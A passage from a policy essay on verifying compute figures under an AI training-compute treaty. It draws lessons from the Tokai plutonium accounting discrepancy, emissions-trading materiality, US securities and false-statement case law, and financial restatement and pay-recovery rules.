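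| 12 kg | Stuck to pieces of the metal tubes that had held the fuel |
| 59 kg | No specific cause |

The operator had to improve its measurements to establish these amounts. It used better chemical analysis to measure the plutonium in the waste tanks, and a neutron detector it developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory to measure the plutonium on the metal tubes.

MEXT considered the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, reasonable given the errors in the measurements and reactor calculations. The IAEA confirmed that the corrected figures were sound and found no sign of diversion. But 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, so the accounts alone could not have ruled out a theft. The inspectors also relied on surveillance and inspections of the plant.

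About half of the 206 kg discrepancy was real plutonium that had bypassed the measuring point, so the ministry's description of it as a computational error, reported in The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), is too mild. A compute total that omits a data centre has a similar fault, and measuring utilisation more accurately at the other data centres would not reveal it.

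The correction also took years. The IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to sample the waste, and Japan learned in 1998 that the results differed from the operator's figures, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The public announcement came more than four years later. MEXT admitted that the correction had taken too long and promised to respond faster.

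In an earlier, separate case at Tokai, officials admitted in May 1994 that 154 pounds (70 kg) of plutonium had built up as dust inside equipment on a fuel production line, according to WISE (1994), an anti-nuclear information service. In both cases, much of the discrepancy was material still on the site but missing from the accounts.

### What a compute treaty could borrow

The most useful idea from emissions reporting is to limit uncertainty and misstatements separately. A treaty could accept 10% measurement uncertainty in a final compute figure but set a much lower materiality level, perhaps 2%, for omissions and mistakes. If the officer's records left out a data centre that contributed 3% of the total, she could not defend the omission by citing the 10% allowance for measurement uncertainty.

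Nuclear accounting applies an even stricter rule to countable items. In a store that holds only separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero, and any other result indicates a problem. Data centres, chips and training runs are also countable, so a treaty could tolerate some uncertainty in utilisation but none in the list of data centres.

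Larger developers need tighter percentage limits, as larger power stations do, because the same percentage error is a larger absolute amount. A fleet of 100,000 H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^27 operations. If the developer can't account for 1% of them, the gap is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough for a training run that exceeds a limit of 10^25. For a developer with 1,000 such chips, the same 1% is 1.2 × 10^23. As with plutonium, accounting may never be precise enough for the largest fleets, so inspectors would need other evidence as well.

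A treaty could also require a balance of chip-hours, modelled on the plutonium balance. Suppose a developer has 5,000 H100s for 90 days, or 10.8 million chip-hours. Its logs record 6.3 million for the certified run, 2.8 million for other jobs and 0.9 million for repairs and idle time, which leaves 0.8 million unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation, the certified run used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the missing hours could have supplied up to 1.1 × 10^24 more. If all of those hours went to the certified run, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25, just over a limit of 10^25. The missing hours wouldn't prove a breach, but they would justify asking the developer to account for them.

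The discrepancy at Tokai led to years of joint technical work, not to an accusation. A compute treaty should also require investigation before accusation, but with a deadline. Unlike the IAEA, which deals with governments, a compute treaty would put individual officers at risk of prosecution. An officer who finds a gap might therefore be tempted to keep quiet about it, unless the law makes early disclosure safe.

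The biggest difference is that computation leaves no stock of material to measure again. Investigators could explain most of the Tokai discrepancy because the plutonium was still in the waste tanks and on the metal tubes. After a training run, inspectors can count the chips and time the same software on them, but this shows how fast the chips run now, not how fast they ran during training. If a company deletes its training logs, the information in them may be lost permanently.

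The Acid Rain Program's rule for missing data would help with gaps in training logs. Suppose a company has logs for 90 days of a 100-day run, with an average utilisation of 40% and a highest daily figure of 46%. If it had to use 46% for the ten missing days, its total would be 1.5% higher than if it used the average. A company near a limit would then have a good reason to keep every log.

The 5% and 2% levels from emissions trading don't transfer directly to a ban. A site that understates its emissions by 2% surrenders about 2% too few allowances, so the consequences of an error grow in proportion to its size. Under a ban, the consequences depend on how close the figure is to the limit. The Commission's other test, whether a misstatement could change how the authority treats the report, suits a ban better because it catches a small error that moves a figure across the limit.

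## When an error is large enough to matter

American courts have long decided which false statements are important enough to have legal consequences. They use one test for what companies tell investors and another for what people tell the government. A compute certificate partly resembles both kinds of statement, because it is a company's account of its own activity and officials will act on it.

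### The reasonable investor

The investor test comes from a lawsuit over a takeover. In 1969, National Industries and TSC Industries sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending that National acquire TSC's assets. A shareholder sued because the statement left out several facts, including that National's president was also the chairman of TSC's board. An appeals court sided with the shareholder and defined a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important.

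The US Supreme Court, in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), considered this standard too low. It held that an omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder's decision on how to vote. The fact need not change the vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. TSC's shareholders already knew that National owned 34% of their company and had nominated half its directors, so disclosing the chairman's other job may not have added much to what they knew.

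The case also shows how much a percentage depends on the baseline. The statement promised shareholders a substantial premium over the market price. At the share prices printed in the statement, the premium on TSC's common stock was 22%. The appeals court used a bank's lower valuation of one part of the payment and got 2%. The companies used the same valuation, but with share prices from a month earlier, when they had set the terms, and got 14%. The Supreme Court left the question of whether the difference was material for trial.

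The Court worried that a low threshold for materiality would lead nervous managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A compute officer who faced prison for every small omission would likewise overwhelm inspectors with trivial details.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court applied the same test to fraud in share trading. Basic, a supplier to the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, then announced one. It argued that merger talks are immaterial until the companies agree on price and structure. The Court rejected this rule because treating any single fact as always decisive would cover too much or too little. It also rejected the appeals court's view that the talks became material just because Basic had denied them. When an event is uncertain, the Court said, materiality depends on how likely the event is and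 how much it would matter.

The Court took the same approach to statistics in 2011, according to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases*. It rejected a company's argument that information could be material only if it was statistically significant.

### The 5% rule of thumb

Some companies and auditors nevertheless treated any error under 5% as immaterial, and some took advantage of the rule. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, complained that companies "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling", according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*. The SEC's staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which explains how the staff apply the law but isn't a formal rule.

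The staff gave the example of a company whose errors together overstate its net income by 4%, with no single item wrong by more than 5%. Its managers and auditor can't conclude from these percentages alone that the errors are immaterial. The staff accepted a 5% threshold as a first step, but wrote that relying only on a percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

The bulletin lists nine circumstances that can make a small error material. The right-hand column of the table gives suggested analogies for compute, which are not part of the bulletin.

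| A small error may be material if it... | Possible equivalent for compute |
|---|---|
| Concerns something the company can measure precisely, not an estimate | A data centre is missing from the list |
| Masks a change in earnings or another trend | Growth in a model's quarterly compute disappears |
| Hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | A run that exceeded its forecast seems to have met it |
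| Turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse | The figure moves across the limit |
| Concerns an important part of the business | The error is in the figure for the most capable model |
| Affects compliance with regulations | The developer avoids a duty to notify or get a licence |
| Affects compliance with loan terms or other contracts | A run seems to have ended at its agreed stopping point |
| Increases managers' pay | Managers get a bonus for staying under the limit |
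| Conceals an unlawful transaction | An undeclared training run stays hidden |

The first factor reflects a principle in American accounting standards that the acceptable error may be larger when precision is harder to achieve. A company can usually estimate its unpaid bills more accurately than the cost of a pending lawsuit, so the same error can be material for the bills but not for the lawsuit. It would also justify a stricter limit for omitting a data centre than for misestimating utilisation.

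The staff were stricter about small errors that managers make on purpose. Intent doesn't automatically make an error material, but it is evidence that the error matters, since managers are unlikely to alter a figure they think nobody cares about. Investors would presumably also want to know if every earnings figure was subject to what the staff called a "management-directed margin of misstatement".

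A deliberate error can be illegal even if it is immaterial. American law requires listed companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", meaning the level of detail that would satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs. When judging an error, the SEC's staff consider how significant it is, how it arose, what it would cost to correct and how clear the accounting rules are. Small clerical slips in the normal course of business generally don't break the requirement, but it probably is broken if managers know about an error and could fix it cheaply, but leave it in place to improve the company's reported earnings. A compute treaty could have a similar rule for records, requiring a developer that finds a missing log to add it even if it changes the total by only 0.5%.

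### What could influence an official

The test for statements to the government is easier to meet. In the leading case, *Kungys v. United States* (1988), the government wanted to revoke the citizenship of Juozas Kungys, who had lied about his date and place of birth. The Supreme Court held that a false statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the official decision. The statement doesn't need to have influenced anyone, as the Justice Department's *1748. Elements Of Perjury* explains for testimony.

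Even this test didn't cover every lie. Kungys admitted that he had deliberately given a false birthplace and birth date, but the lead opinion, by three of the eight justices who took part, found that the government had not shown these lies were material. His place and date of birth had no bearing on whether he qualified for citizenship, and the government had not shown that the true ones would have led officials to any facts that did.

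In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the defendant had inflated property values and misreported closing costs on forms for government-insured loans. The Supreme Court divided materiality into three questions: what the person said, what decision the agency was making, and whether the statement was material to that decision. The trial judge had told the jury that the statements were material, but the Court ruled that the jury must decide this. An officer who certifies a compute figure under a law against material false statements therefore can't be sure what a jury will later think the inspectors would have done with the correct number.

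The same compute figure can be material under one of these tests and immaterial under the other. Suppose a company certifies 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP under a limit of 10^25, but the true total is 9.95 × 10^24. The training was lawful and cost about 1.5% more than the company thought, which few investors would care about. But if inspectors examine the logs of every model certified above 9.9 × 10^24, the false figure could have led them to skip this one, which makes it material under the test for statements to officials.

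The opposite can happen far below the limit. Suppose a small company certifies 2.0 × 10^24 when the true total is 2.5 × 10^24. The same missing chip-hours make its accounts show training costs of $20 million instead of $25 million, and a profit of $3 million instead of a loss of $2 million. Investors would want to know about the error, but an inspector enforcing only a limit of 10^25 would make the same decision with either figure.

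Legislators can also leave out a materiality requirement. In *Kungys*, the Supreme Court held that a separate rule against false testimony by immigrants applies whether or not the lie is material. The Supreme Court (1997) later ruled that materiality isn't part of the crime of knowingly making a false statement to a federally insured bank. A treaty could likewise punish officers for certifying any figure they know to be false, so that the small size of a deliberate lie would be no defense. Honest errors would still need some test of size, because punishing all of them would be much too harsh.

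### Four tests for a compute figure

A treaty could use at least four tests of materiality:

- **Fixed percentage:** the error is more than 5% of the reported figure.
- **Legal status:** the reported and corrected figures are on different sides of the limit.
- **Distance from the limit:** the error is more than half of the room left between the reported figure and the limit.
- **Qualitative factors:** the circumstances make the error important, as in the SEC staff's list.

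The 5% and the half used in the tests are illustrative. The table applies the tests to two understated figures under a limit of 10^25. The first company reports 9.8 × 10^24 (98% of the limit), and correcting its 4% error raises the figure to 1.019 × 10^25, which is above the limit. The second reports 2.0 × 10^24 (20% of the limit), and correcting its 25% error raises the figure to 2.5 × 10^24, which is still below it.

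| Test | 4% error at 98% of the limit | 25% error at 20% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage | Immaterial | Material |
| Legal status | Material: the model is over the limit | Immaterial: both figures are under it |
| Distance from the limit | Material: 196% of the remaining room | Immaterial: 6% of the remaining room |
| Qualitative factors | Material: the error hides a breach | Probably immaterial, unless it was deliberate or conceals something else |

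For a ban, the fixed percentage lets through the first error, which matters, and counts the second as material even though it is harmless. Expressing the errors as a share of the limit doesn't help, because the harmless error is also larger in absolute terms, at 5 × 10^23 FLOP compared with 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The legal-status test gives the right answer in both cases, but it depends partly on luck. Two equally careless companies might each make a 4% error by forgetting a data centre. The one that reported 9.8 × 10^24 has crossed the limit, while the one that reported 9.5 × 10^24 has not, because its corrected figure is 9.88 × 10^24.

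The corrected figure of 1.019 × 10^25 is also uncertain. With a standard error of 5%, there is about a 65% chance that the true total is over the limit, which isn't enough to prove a breach. But with the same relative error, the original figure of 9.8 × 10^24 implied a chance of only 34%. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning about probability in *Basic*, an error is surely material if correcting it nearly doubles the estimated chance of a breach. Inspectors should therefore be able to treat the misstatement as material without first proving that the model was over the limit. For the model at 20%, the chance is practically zero before and after the correction.

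The distance test catches some errors before they cross the line. If R is the reported figure, C the corrected figure and T the limit, the share of the remaining room that the error uses up is

(C − R) / (T − R).

An error that uses up 100% of the room below the limit puts the corrected figure exactly at the limit, so a lower cut-off such as 50% gives inspectors an earlier warning. Correcting the 1.5% error raised a model's figure from 9.8 to 9.95 × 10^24. That used up 75% of the room, so the error would count as material at a 50% cut-off, and the company's next update might have used up the rest.

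This test becomes too strict very close to the limit. For a reported figure of 9.99 × 10^24, half of the remaining room is only 0.05% of the figure, and no developer can measure compute that precisely. A guard band solves this problem by barring officers from certifying figures so close to the limit. With a standard error of 5%, the highest figure an officer could certify would be about 9.2 × 10^24, and the cut-off for a material error would be about 4% of that figure.

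The test is too lenient for models far below the limit. A company could report 2.0 × 10^24 for a model that took 5.9 × 10^24, and the error would use up less than half of the room below the limit. A company that is wrong by a factor of three has bad records, which may also affect the figures for its other models, so the treaty would also need a percentage above which any error is material. The 25% error in the table might be material under that rule, depending on where the drafters set the percentage.

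Qualitative factors handle unforeseen cases best, but their results are the hardest to predict. An officer can calculate a percentage or a distance before she signs, but she can't know how a jury will weigh nine circumstances. It is probably best to combine the distance test with an outer percentage limit and a short list of circumstances, such as a hidden training run, that make an error of any size material.

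### Errors that build up

An error that is immaterial in each report can become material over time. The SEC staff's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) addresses this with the example of a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. Accountants had two ways to measure the error in the fifth year. The "rollover" approach counts only the current year's error of $20. The "iron curtain" approach counts the full $100 error on the year-end balance sheet.

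Under the rollover approach, a company can let an error grow until removing it would distort a whole year's results. Some companies had concluded that they should then leave the error in place forever. If the company instead removes the whole $100 in the fifth year, its balance sheet is correct but that year's expenses are $80 too low, which the iron curtain approach doesn't count as an error. The staff therefore told companies to use both approaches and adjust their accounts if either one shows a material error.

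Suppose a company certifies each quarter that its chips performed a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but each time leaves out 10^24 FLOP from a rented data centre. Each quarterly figure is about 2% too low. After six quarters, the error is still 10^24 FLOP under a current-period test but 6 × 10^24 FLOP under a cumulative test.

The cumulative error is still only 2% of the company's total reported compute. But if the rented data centre was doing reinforcement learning for a single model, certified at 5 × 10^24, that model's true total is 1.1 × 10^25. Inspectors would miss the breach if they compared the error with the company's total instead of with the limit for that model.

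A current-period test is still useful for errors of timing. If a developer records the last 10^24 FLOP of a training run one quarter late, its running total is correct by the end of the next quarter, and a cumulative test at that point finds no error. But both quarterly figures were wrong, and inspectors may have learned too late that the model had crossed a threshold. A developer also has to show the correction for the six omissions separately, because adding 6 × 10^24 FLOP to the latest quarter would make that quarter's figure 5 × 10^24 too high.

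Errors in opposite directions can offset each other, so the SEC's staff told companies to consider each error separately before adding them up. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount. The staff also urged particular care before offsetting an error in an estimate against an error in something the company can measure precisely. If a developer forgets a data centre that contributed 3% of the total and overestimates its utilisation by about the same amount, the certified figure will look right. But the next figure will be wrong if the developer corrects only one of the mistakes.

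### From investors to inspectors

A fixed percentage is a more sensible starting point for investors than for a compute treaty. If a company's profit is slightly lower than investors thought, its shares are usually worth slightly less, whereas a training run is either banned or allowed.

The analogy works better for the exceptions on the SEC staff's list, because some of them also involve thresholds. In one of the staff's examples, a change in the value of a company's inventory is too small to matter to its income but puts the company in default on its loans. A compute limit can make a small difference decisive in the same way. The materiality tests in European emissions trading also treat a small error as material if it could change an authority's decision.

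Inspectors may also have little information except the certificate, whereas investors can compare an earnings figure with news, competitors' results and the company's other disclosures. An error in the certificate therefore affects more of what an inspector knows. A court can compensate an investor for a loss, but it can't undo the training of a dangerous model. Both differences are reasons for a stricter standard for compute figures than for company accounts.

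The best substitute for the reasonable investor is a reasonable inspector. This should be a hypothetical inspector who is competent and understands the stated uncertainty, because an actual inspector might be careless or suspicious of everything. The treaty should list the decisions that depend on the certified figure, such as whether to accept the certificate, examine the logs, require a licence or halt the training. Jurors would then know which decision to consider under the second part of the *Gaudin* test.

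Whether an error is material shouldn't depend on what other governments consider important. That standard is plausible, because those governments accept limits on their own companies on the understanding that everyone else does too. But a rival government could call any error important for political reasons, and an officer's liability shouldn't depend on relations between states.

The treaty would also have to choose between penalising an error that *could* influence the inspector and penalising only one that probably *would*. American law can reasonably use the first, lower standard for false statements to officials because the crime also requires a knowing lie. If the treaty also penalises carelessness, the higher standard from *TSC* is fairer for careless errors.

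The remaining question is whether to publish a numerical safe zone, a size below which an error has no consequences. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court gave little weight to the convenience of a clear rule for managers. But that was a civil case, and an officer who risks prison has a stronger claim to know the rule in advance. However, Levitt's complaint shows how companies may exploit a published percentage.

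A limited safe zone seems wise. It could cover honest errors of less than 5% that, together with the company's other known errors, use up less than half of the remaining room below the limit. The 4% error at 98% of the limit would fall outside it because the error was larger than the remaining room. The 25% error at 20% of the limit would also fall outside, but that would only mean that inspectors had to look at the circumstances. The safe zone should protect the officer from a penalty, but the company should still have to correct the figure.

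A company could still make deliberate errors of 4% and call them honest mistakes. Inspectors would have trouble proving intent from a single certificate, but they would expect the company to explain a long run of understatements, all just under 5%.

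## Correcting an issued figure: lessons from financial restatements

A training-compute figure may turn out to be wrong months or years after an officer signs it. Under accounting standards, the remedy for a wrong figure in a company's accounts depends on why the number changed. The company must correct its old accounts if it overlooked information it already had, but normally changes only later accounts if it learned something new. A compute treaty could treat old certificates similarly, but it would have to depart from accounting practice in a few places.

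### Three reasons for a number to change

The American accounting standard ASC 250 and its international equivalent, IAS 8, both distinguish an error from a change in estimate and a change in accounting policy. ASC 250 takes much of its text from *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* (2005) by FASB, the board that writes accounting rules for the United States. IAS 8 is *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* by the IASB, the board that writes rules for many other countries.

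Under IAS 8, an error is an omission or misstatement that arises because a company failed to use, or misused, reliable information. The information must have been available when the company approved the accounts, and the company must have been reasonably able to obtain and use it. Errors include arithmetic mistakes, misapplied rules, oversights and fraud, so an error can be innocent or deliberate. The American definition is similar and includes "oversight or misuse of facts that existed at the time", but it has no separate condition that the company could reasonably have obtained those facts. If the error is material, the company restates its earlier accounts as if the error had never happened.

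A change in estimate results from new information. Suppose a company buys a machine for $100,000, expects it to last ten years and records an expense of $10,000 a year. After four years, it learns that the machine will last only eight years in total. It spreads the remaining $60,000 over the next four years, at $15,000 a year, and does not change the accounts for the first four. FASB forbids companies to restate earlier accounts because of a change in estimate.

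A company changes its accounting policy when it measures the same thing by a different rule. It may do this only if a new standard requires it or if the new rule gives better information. New standards usually include instructions for the transition. Without them, the company recalculates earlier years as if it had always used the new rule.

To apply these categories to compute, suppose an officer certified 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP under a limit of 10^25. The table shows three discoveries that could change the figure a year later.

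| Discovery | New figure (FLOP) | Category | Old certificate | Later certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula left out attention, although the company knew the model's design and the length of its texts | 9.8 × 10^24 | Error | Reopen and correct | Start from the corrected figure |
| A new tool gives a utilisation of 38% instead of 36% | 9.5 × 10^24 | Change in estimate | Leave in place | Start from the new estimate |
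| A new rule counts private synthetic data, on which the company used 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Change in policy | Leave in place under the old rule | Use the new rule for new training runs |

The wrong formula should reopen the certificate even if the officer asked several engineers to check it, because the company had all the facts it needed. Whether she deserves a penalty is a separate question.

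The better measurement shouldn't reopen the certificate, because the officer used the best information she had. But the new estimate must go into the model's running total, or every later certificate would start from a figure the company no longer believes. It may also require immediate action. If the new tool had given a utilisation of 44%, the total would have been 1.1 × 10^25. The officer's estimate would still have been sound when she signed it, but the model would probably be over the limit. A treaty therefore needs a duty to report such a discovery even if nobody made an error.

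The accounting default is to apply a new rule to past figures as well. Doing this with the new rule on synthetic data would be unfair under a treaty, because it would make a training run forbidden that was lawful when it took place. Recalculated figures are still useful for comparison. Without them, a regulator might think models had grown by 22% when only the counting rule had changed. Companies could supply those figures for information, without an officer having to certify them under penalty.

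Companies sometimes also change accounting policy by choice. An American listed company that does so may need a letter from its independent accountant stating that the new method is preferable, according to KPMG's *Accounting changes and error corrections* (2025). Requiring a similar letter from AI developers would make it harder for them to switch conventions just to lower their totals. If a developer's old convention was never allowed, moving to an accepted one would be the correction of an error, which is how FASB treats the equivalent change in accounting.

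### Where the categories blur

Companies have a reason to call an error a change in estimate, because a change in estimate doesn't require a restatement. *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, therefore tells companies to check whether the information behind a change is new. If a company adds data that it accidentally left out, or repairs a formula, it is correcting an error. IAS 8 likewise treats an improved measurement technique as a change in estimate only if it doesn't correct an error. Under the same rule, an AI developer couldn't avoid restating a compute figure by describing a repaired formula as an improved method.

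An issuer also has to decide whether a correction fixes an error or reflects a change in estimate before testing its size. In their example of a liability overstated by $20 a year, the SEC's staff told readers to assume that the cause was an error, not a change in estimate. If it had been a change in estimate, there would have been no past misstatement to measure.

The hardest case for compute is probably information that existed but that nobody looked at. Suppose accurate utilisation readings sat on a company's server for a year before an engineer found them. Under IAS 8, overlooking the readings is an error if the company could reasonably have been expected to find them before the officer signed, and lawyers could argue about that at length. A treaty could avoid most of the argument by listing the records that an officer must consult. Missing a reading in a listed record would then be an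 error. A developer that claimed to have new information from elsewhere would have to state when that information first became available.

IAS 8 also forbids using hindsight to correct an error. If a company corrects an old error in what it owed for employees' sick leave, it must ignore a severe flu season that came after it approved the accounts. The IFRS Foundation explains in its account of the board's reasoning that correcting the error isn't hindsight, because the company already had the information it needed.

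The same ban on hindsight would stop inspectors from judging a compute officer's choice of utilisation by readings she couldn't have had. But it shouldn't limit the corrected figure, since inspectors need the best estimate available now. A corrected certificate could therefore give both the figure she should have certified at the time and the best current estimate. Suppose she certified 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP but left out a data centre that contributed 0.5 × 10^24, and new readings later raise the whole total by 4%. She should have certified 9.5 × 10^24, so her company's error is 0.5 × 10^24, even though the best current estimate is 9.88 × 10^24.

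A treaty should be stricter than accounting about missing records. If a company can't work out how an error affected earlier years, for example because it never collected the data, IAS 8 lets it correct its figures only from the earliest date it can. The same rule for compute would reward a developer for losing its logs. Replacing missing data with unfavourable values, as the Acid Rain Program does, would remove that reward.

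### Reissuing old accounts or revising them later

American accountants distinguish two kinds of restatement, which they call "Big R" and "little r". KPMG sets out how a company chooses between them.

If the error was material to the old accounts, the company must reissue them as soon as it can, which is called a Big R restatement. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the company must also announce publicly, under Item 4.02 of the SEC's Form 8-K, that it or its auditor has concluded nobody should rely on the old accounts.

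A company makes a little r restatement when an error was immaterial to the old accounts but leaving it alone or correcting it all at once would distort the current ones. The company revises the old figures the next time it publishes them. The liability overstated by $20 a year is a typical case. If the error is immaterial however the company treats it, it may correct the error in the current year, revise the old accounts anyway or do nothing.

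The two kinds of restatement can look very different to a reader. According to Wipfli's *ASC 250 Correcting financial statement errors*, a company making a little r restatement discloses the error in a footnote but doesn't have to label the revised columns, and the auditor generally doesn't change its opinion on the old accounts.

A compute treaty could have both kinds of correction. Inspectors would withdraw a certificate if the corrected figure no longer supported what the officer had signed. Otherwise, the developer would revise the figure in its next report. With a standard error of 5%, the guard band starts at about 9.2 × 10^24. If a correction raised a figure from 8.5 to 8.8 × 10^24, the developer would only have to revise it. The officer's company would lose its certificate over the formula error that raised her figure from 9.0 to 9.8 × 10^24, even though both figures are below the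 limit.

An American auditing standard, covered by Compliance Week when it was approved, requires auditors to tell readers whether an adjustment to old accounts comes from a mistake or a change in policy. A compute auditor could do the same, with a change in estimate as a third option.

A new auditor may also be better at finding old errors. *Data Points* (2025), published by the PCAOB, the board that oversees American auditors, reports that about 3% of companies a year made a Big R restatement from 2005 to 2024. Just under 30% of these restatements came within a year of a change of auditor, although only 11% of companies change auditor in an average year. But companies with bad accounts may lose their auditors more often, so the figures don't prove that changing auditors uncovers errors.

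Warnings from managers seem to be less useful. Managers of American listed companies must assess their own financial controls each year and disclose any "material weakness", a flaw that could let a material error through. *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, a study from the Center for Audit Quality, which is affiliated with the American accountants' institute, found that companies with restatements were more likely to have control problems, but that managers' disclosures of weaknesses didn't predict restatements. Managers may often discover the weakness only when they discover the error. Inspectors of AI companies probably couldn't rely on an officer's assurance that her company's logging works either, so they should test the logs themselves.

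### How often companies restate, and how often fraud is involved

The Center for Audit Quality studied 5,793 restatements that American listed companies announced from 2013 to 2022. Of these, 1,352 were Big R and 4,441 were little r, according to the directors' association NACD. The study linked 3% of all restatements and 7% of Big R restatements to fraud.

Even among accounts that could no longer be relied on, about 93% had no known link to fraud. The true share of fraud may be higher, because the study could count only the cases that came to light. Still, these numbers support investigating a wrong compute figure before accusing anyone. They also suggest that severity is an imperfect guide to fraud. Seven per cent of the 1,352 serious restatements is about 95 cases, and 3% of all 5,793 restatements is about 174, which leaves roughly 80 fraud-linked cases among the little r restatements.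 Rounding makes that number very uncertain, but it is unlikely to be zero.

The most common cause of restatement was bad accounting for accruals, reserves and estimates, which companies cited in 30% of cases. An estimate can therefore contain an error in the accounting sense, so a compute officer might have to correct her figure even though it was an estimate.

Restatements have become less common. The Center's yearly total fell from 858 in 2013 to 402 in 2022, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Financial restatements drop, a good sign for reporting quality*. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*, which uses a different database, counted 477 in 2024 and 391 in 2025, the second-lowest total in 20 years.

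The big exception was 2021, when Ideagen counted more than 1,000 restatements by SPACs, companies that list on a stock exchange to buy another business. That April, the SEC's staff explained that some warrants (rights to buy shares later) should be recorded as liabilities. Many SPACs had recorded them as shareholders' equity because a common reading of the rules had spread the same error across the industry. The Center's study shows no such jump, so it must have left out most of these cases, and the two sets of totals don't form one series.

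The same thing could easily happen with compute, since developers share software and legal advice. If a treaty body explained that a widespread reading of its counting rules was wrong, hundreds of certificates might need correcting at once. The body would have to state whether it was adopting a new rule or explaining an old one. A new rule should apply only to later training runs and leave old certificates in place, even though the default in accounting is to apply new rules to the past as well. If the body was explaining an old rule, every affected certificate would contain an error.

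### Taking back pay without proving guilt

Restatements can cost executives money even if they did nothing wrong. Under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer can lose their bonuses and other incentive pay for the 12 months after the company first published the false accounts, along with any profits from selling its shares in that period. The rule applies only if the restatement resulted from misconduct, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the misconduct need not be the executive's own. In 2011, for example, Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the company's fraud.

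Under the SEC's Rule 10D-1, adopted in 2022, stock exchanges must require listed companies to recover incentive pay that executives received because of incorrect accounts, even if nobody committed misconduct. For example, if an executive received a profit-based bonus of $1 million but would have received $700,000 on the corrected accounts, the company must recover the other $300,000. This applies even if she had nothing to do with the accounts, and the company may not compensate her for the loss.

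The pay-recovery rule has a three-year look-back period and covers Big R and little r restatements, according to The National Law Review. In the last quarter of 2025, about 28% of the restating companies in its count did not indicate on their annual reports that they had analysed whether to recover pay. Some may have had no duty to do so, but practice was uneven. The SEC held a roundtable on its executive-pay disclosure rules in June 2025, so the details of the rule may change.

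A rule like this is attractive for a compute treaty because it lets a company recover an officer's gain without proving her guilt. If prosecution were the only response to a false figure, a regulator would have to prove what the officer knew or let her keep whatever she gained, and prosecutors would be tempted to treat weak evidence of intent as proof. If the company could take back a bonus she received for finishing a model within the limit, prosecutors could save criminal charges for cases with good evidence of a lie.

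Few AI executives' pay is likely to depend directly on a compute figure, so the treaty might also need a way to recover the company's gain. It could deduct any excess from the limit on the company's next training run. A company that used 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP under a limit of 10^25 would then have a limit of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP for its next model. The deduction wouldn't make the existing model safer, so inspectors might still have to restrict its use.

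No-fault recovery gives even honest executives a reason to resist a correction, because they lose money whether or not they were at fault. Rule 10D-1 partly deals with this by covering both kinds of restatement, so an executive can't keep her pay by having a Big R restatement classified as a little r. But the rule doesn't apply when a company corrects a small error in its current accounts or leaves an error uncorrected, so an executive may still gain by arguing that an error is too small to require any restatement.

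### Whether companies play down their own errors

Companies normally decide for themselves, with their auditors, whether an error was material, and they have strong reasons to decide that it wasn't. In a 2022 statement quoted by KPMG, Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, listed several: the recovery of executives' pay, damage to reputation, a fall in the share price, lawsuits and closer scrutiny. He warned that a judgement influenced by such fears isn't objective.

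The SEC lists special circumstances to show why a small error may matter. Munter also said that companies, in discussions with the SEC, often used such circumstances to argue that a large error didn't matter. He replied that this argument becomes harder to justify as the error grows.

The trend in restatements fits Munter's concern, at least partly. In an earlier statement that KPMG quotes, he said little r restatements made up nearly 76% of all restatements in 2020, up from about 35% in 2005. In the Center for Audit Quality's data, the Big R share fell from 28% in 2013 to 18% in 2019. Companies could have produced this trend by relabelling severe errors as minor ones, or by getting better at catching severe errors before publishing their accounts.

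The later figures make the first explanation less convincing as a full explanation, because the Big R share rose again to 38% in 2022 even though the pressures on executives hadn't gone away. But the yearly totals imply that the number of Big R restatements fell from about 240 in 2013 to about 153 in 2022. The share rose only because little r restatements fell faster, from about 618 to 249.

More direct evidence comes from a study of more than 2,700 accounting errors between 2009 and 2015 that companies had not treated as Big R. The SEC questioned only 116 of them, about 4%, and only one eventually led to a Big R restatement, according to Intelligize's *Companies Less Likely to Do “Big R” Financial Restatements*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. A company's own judgement was therefore almost always final. Perhaps nearly all the companies had judged their errors correctly, but the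 SEC may also have lacked the time or evidence to overrule them. The numbers can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some companies restate their results over small errors. After completing an investigation into its accounting practices and controls, Icon, a clinical-trials company based in Dublin, planned to restate its results for 2023, 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Icon says revenue accounting issues extended into 2025* (2026). It had overstated its revenue for 2023 and 2024 by less than 2%.

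This evidence is a good reason not to let an AI developer decide alone which of its errors matter, though it doesn't prove that executives routinely misjudge errors on purpose. An inspector may never hear of a compute error that a developer has dismissed as minor.

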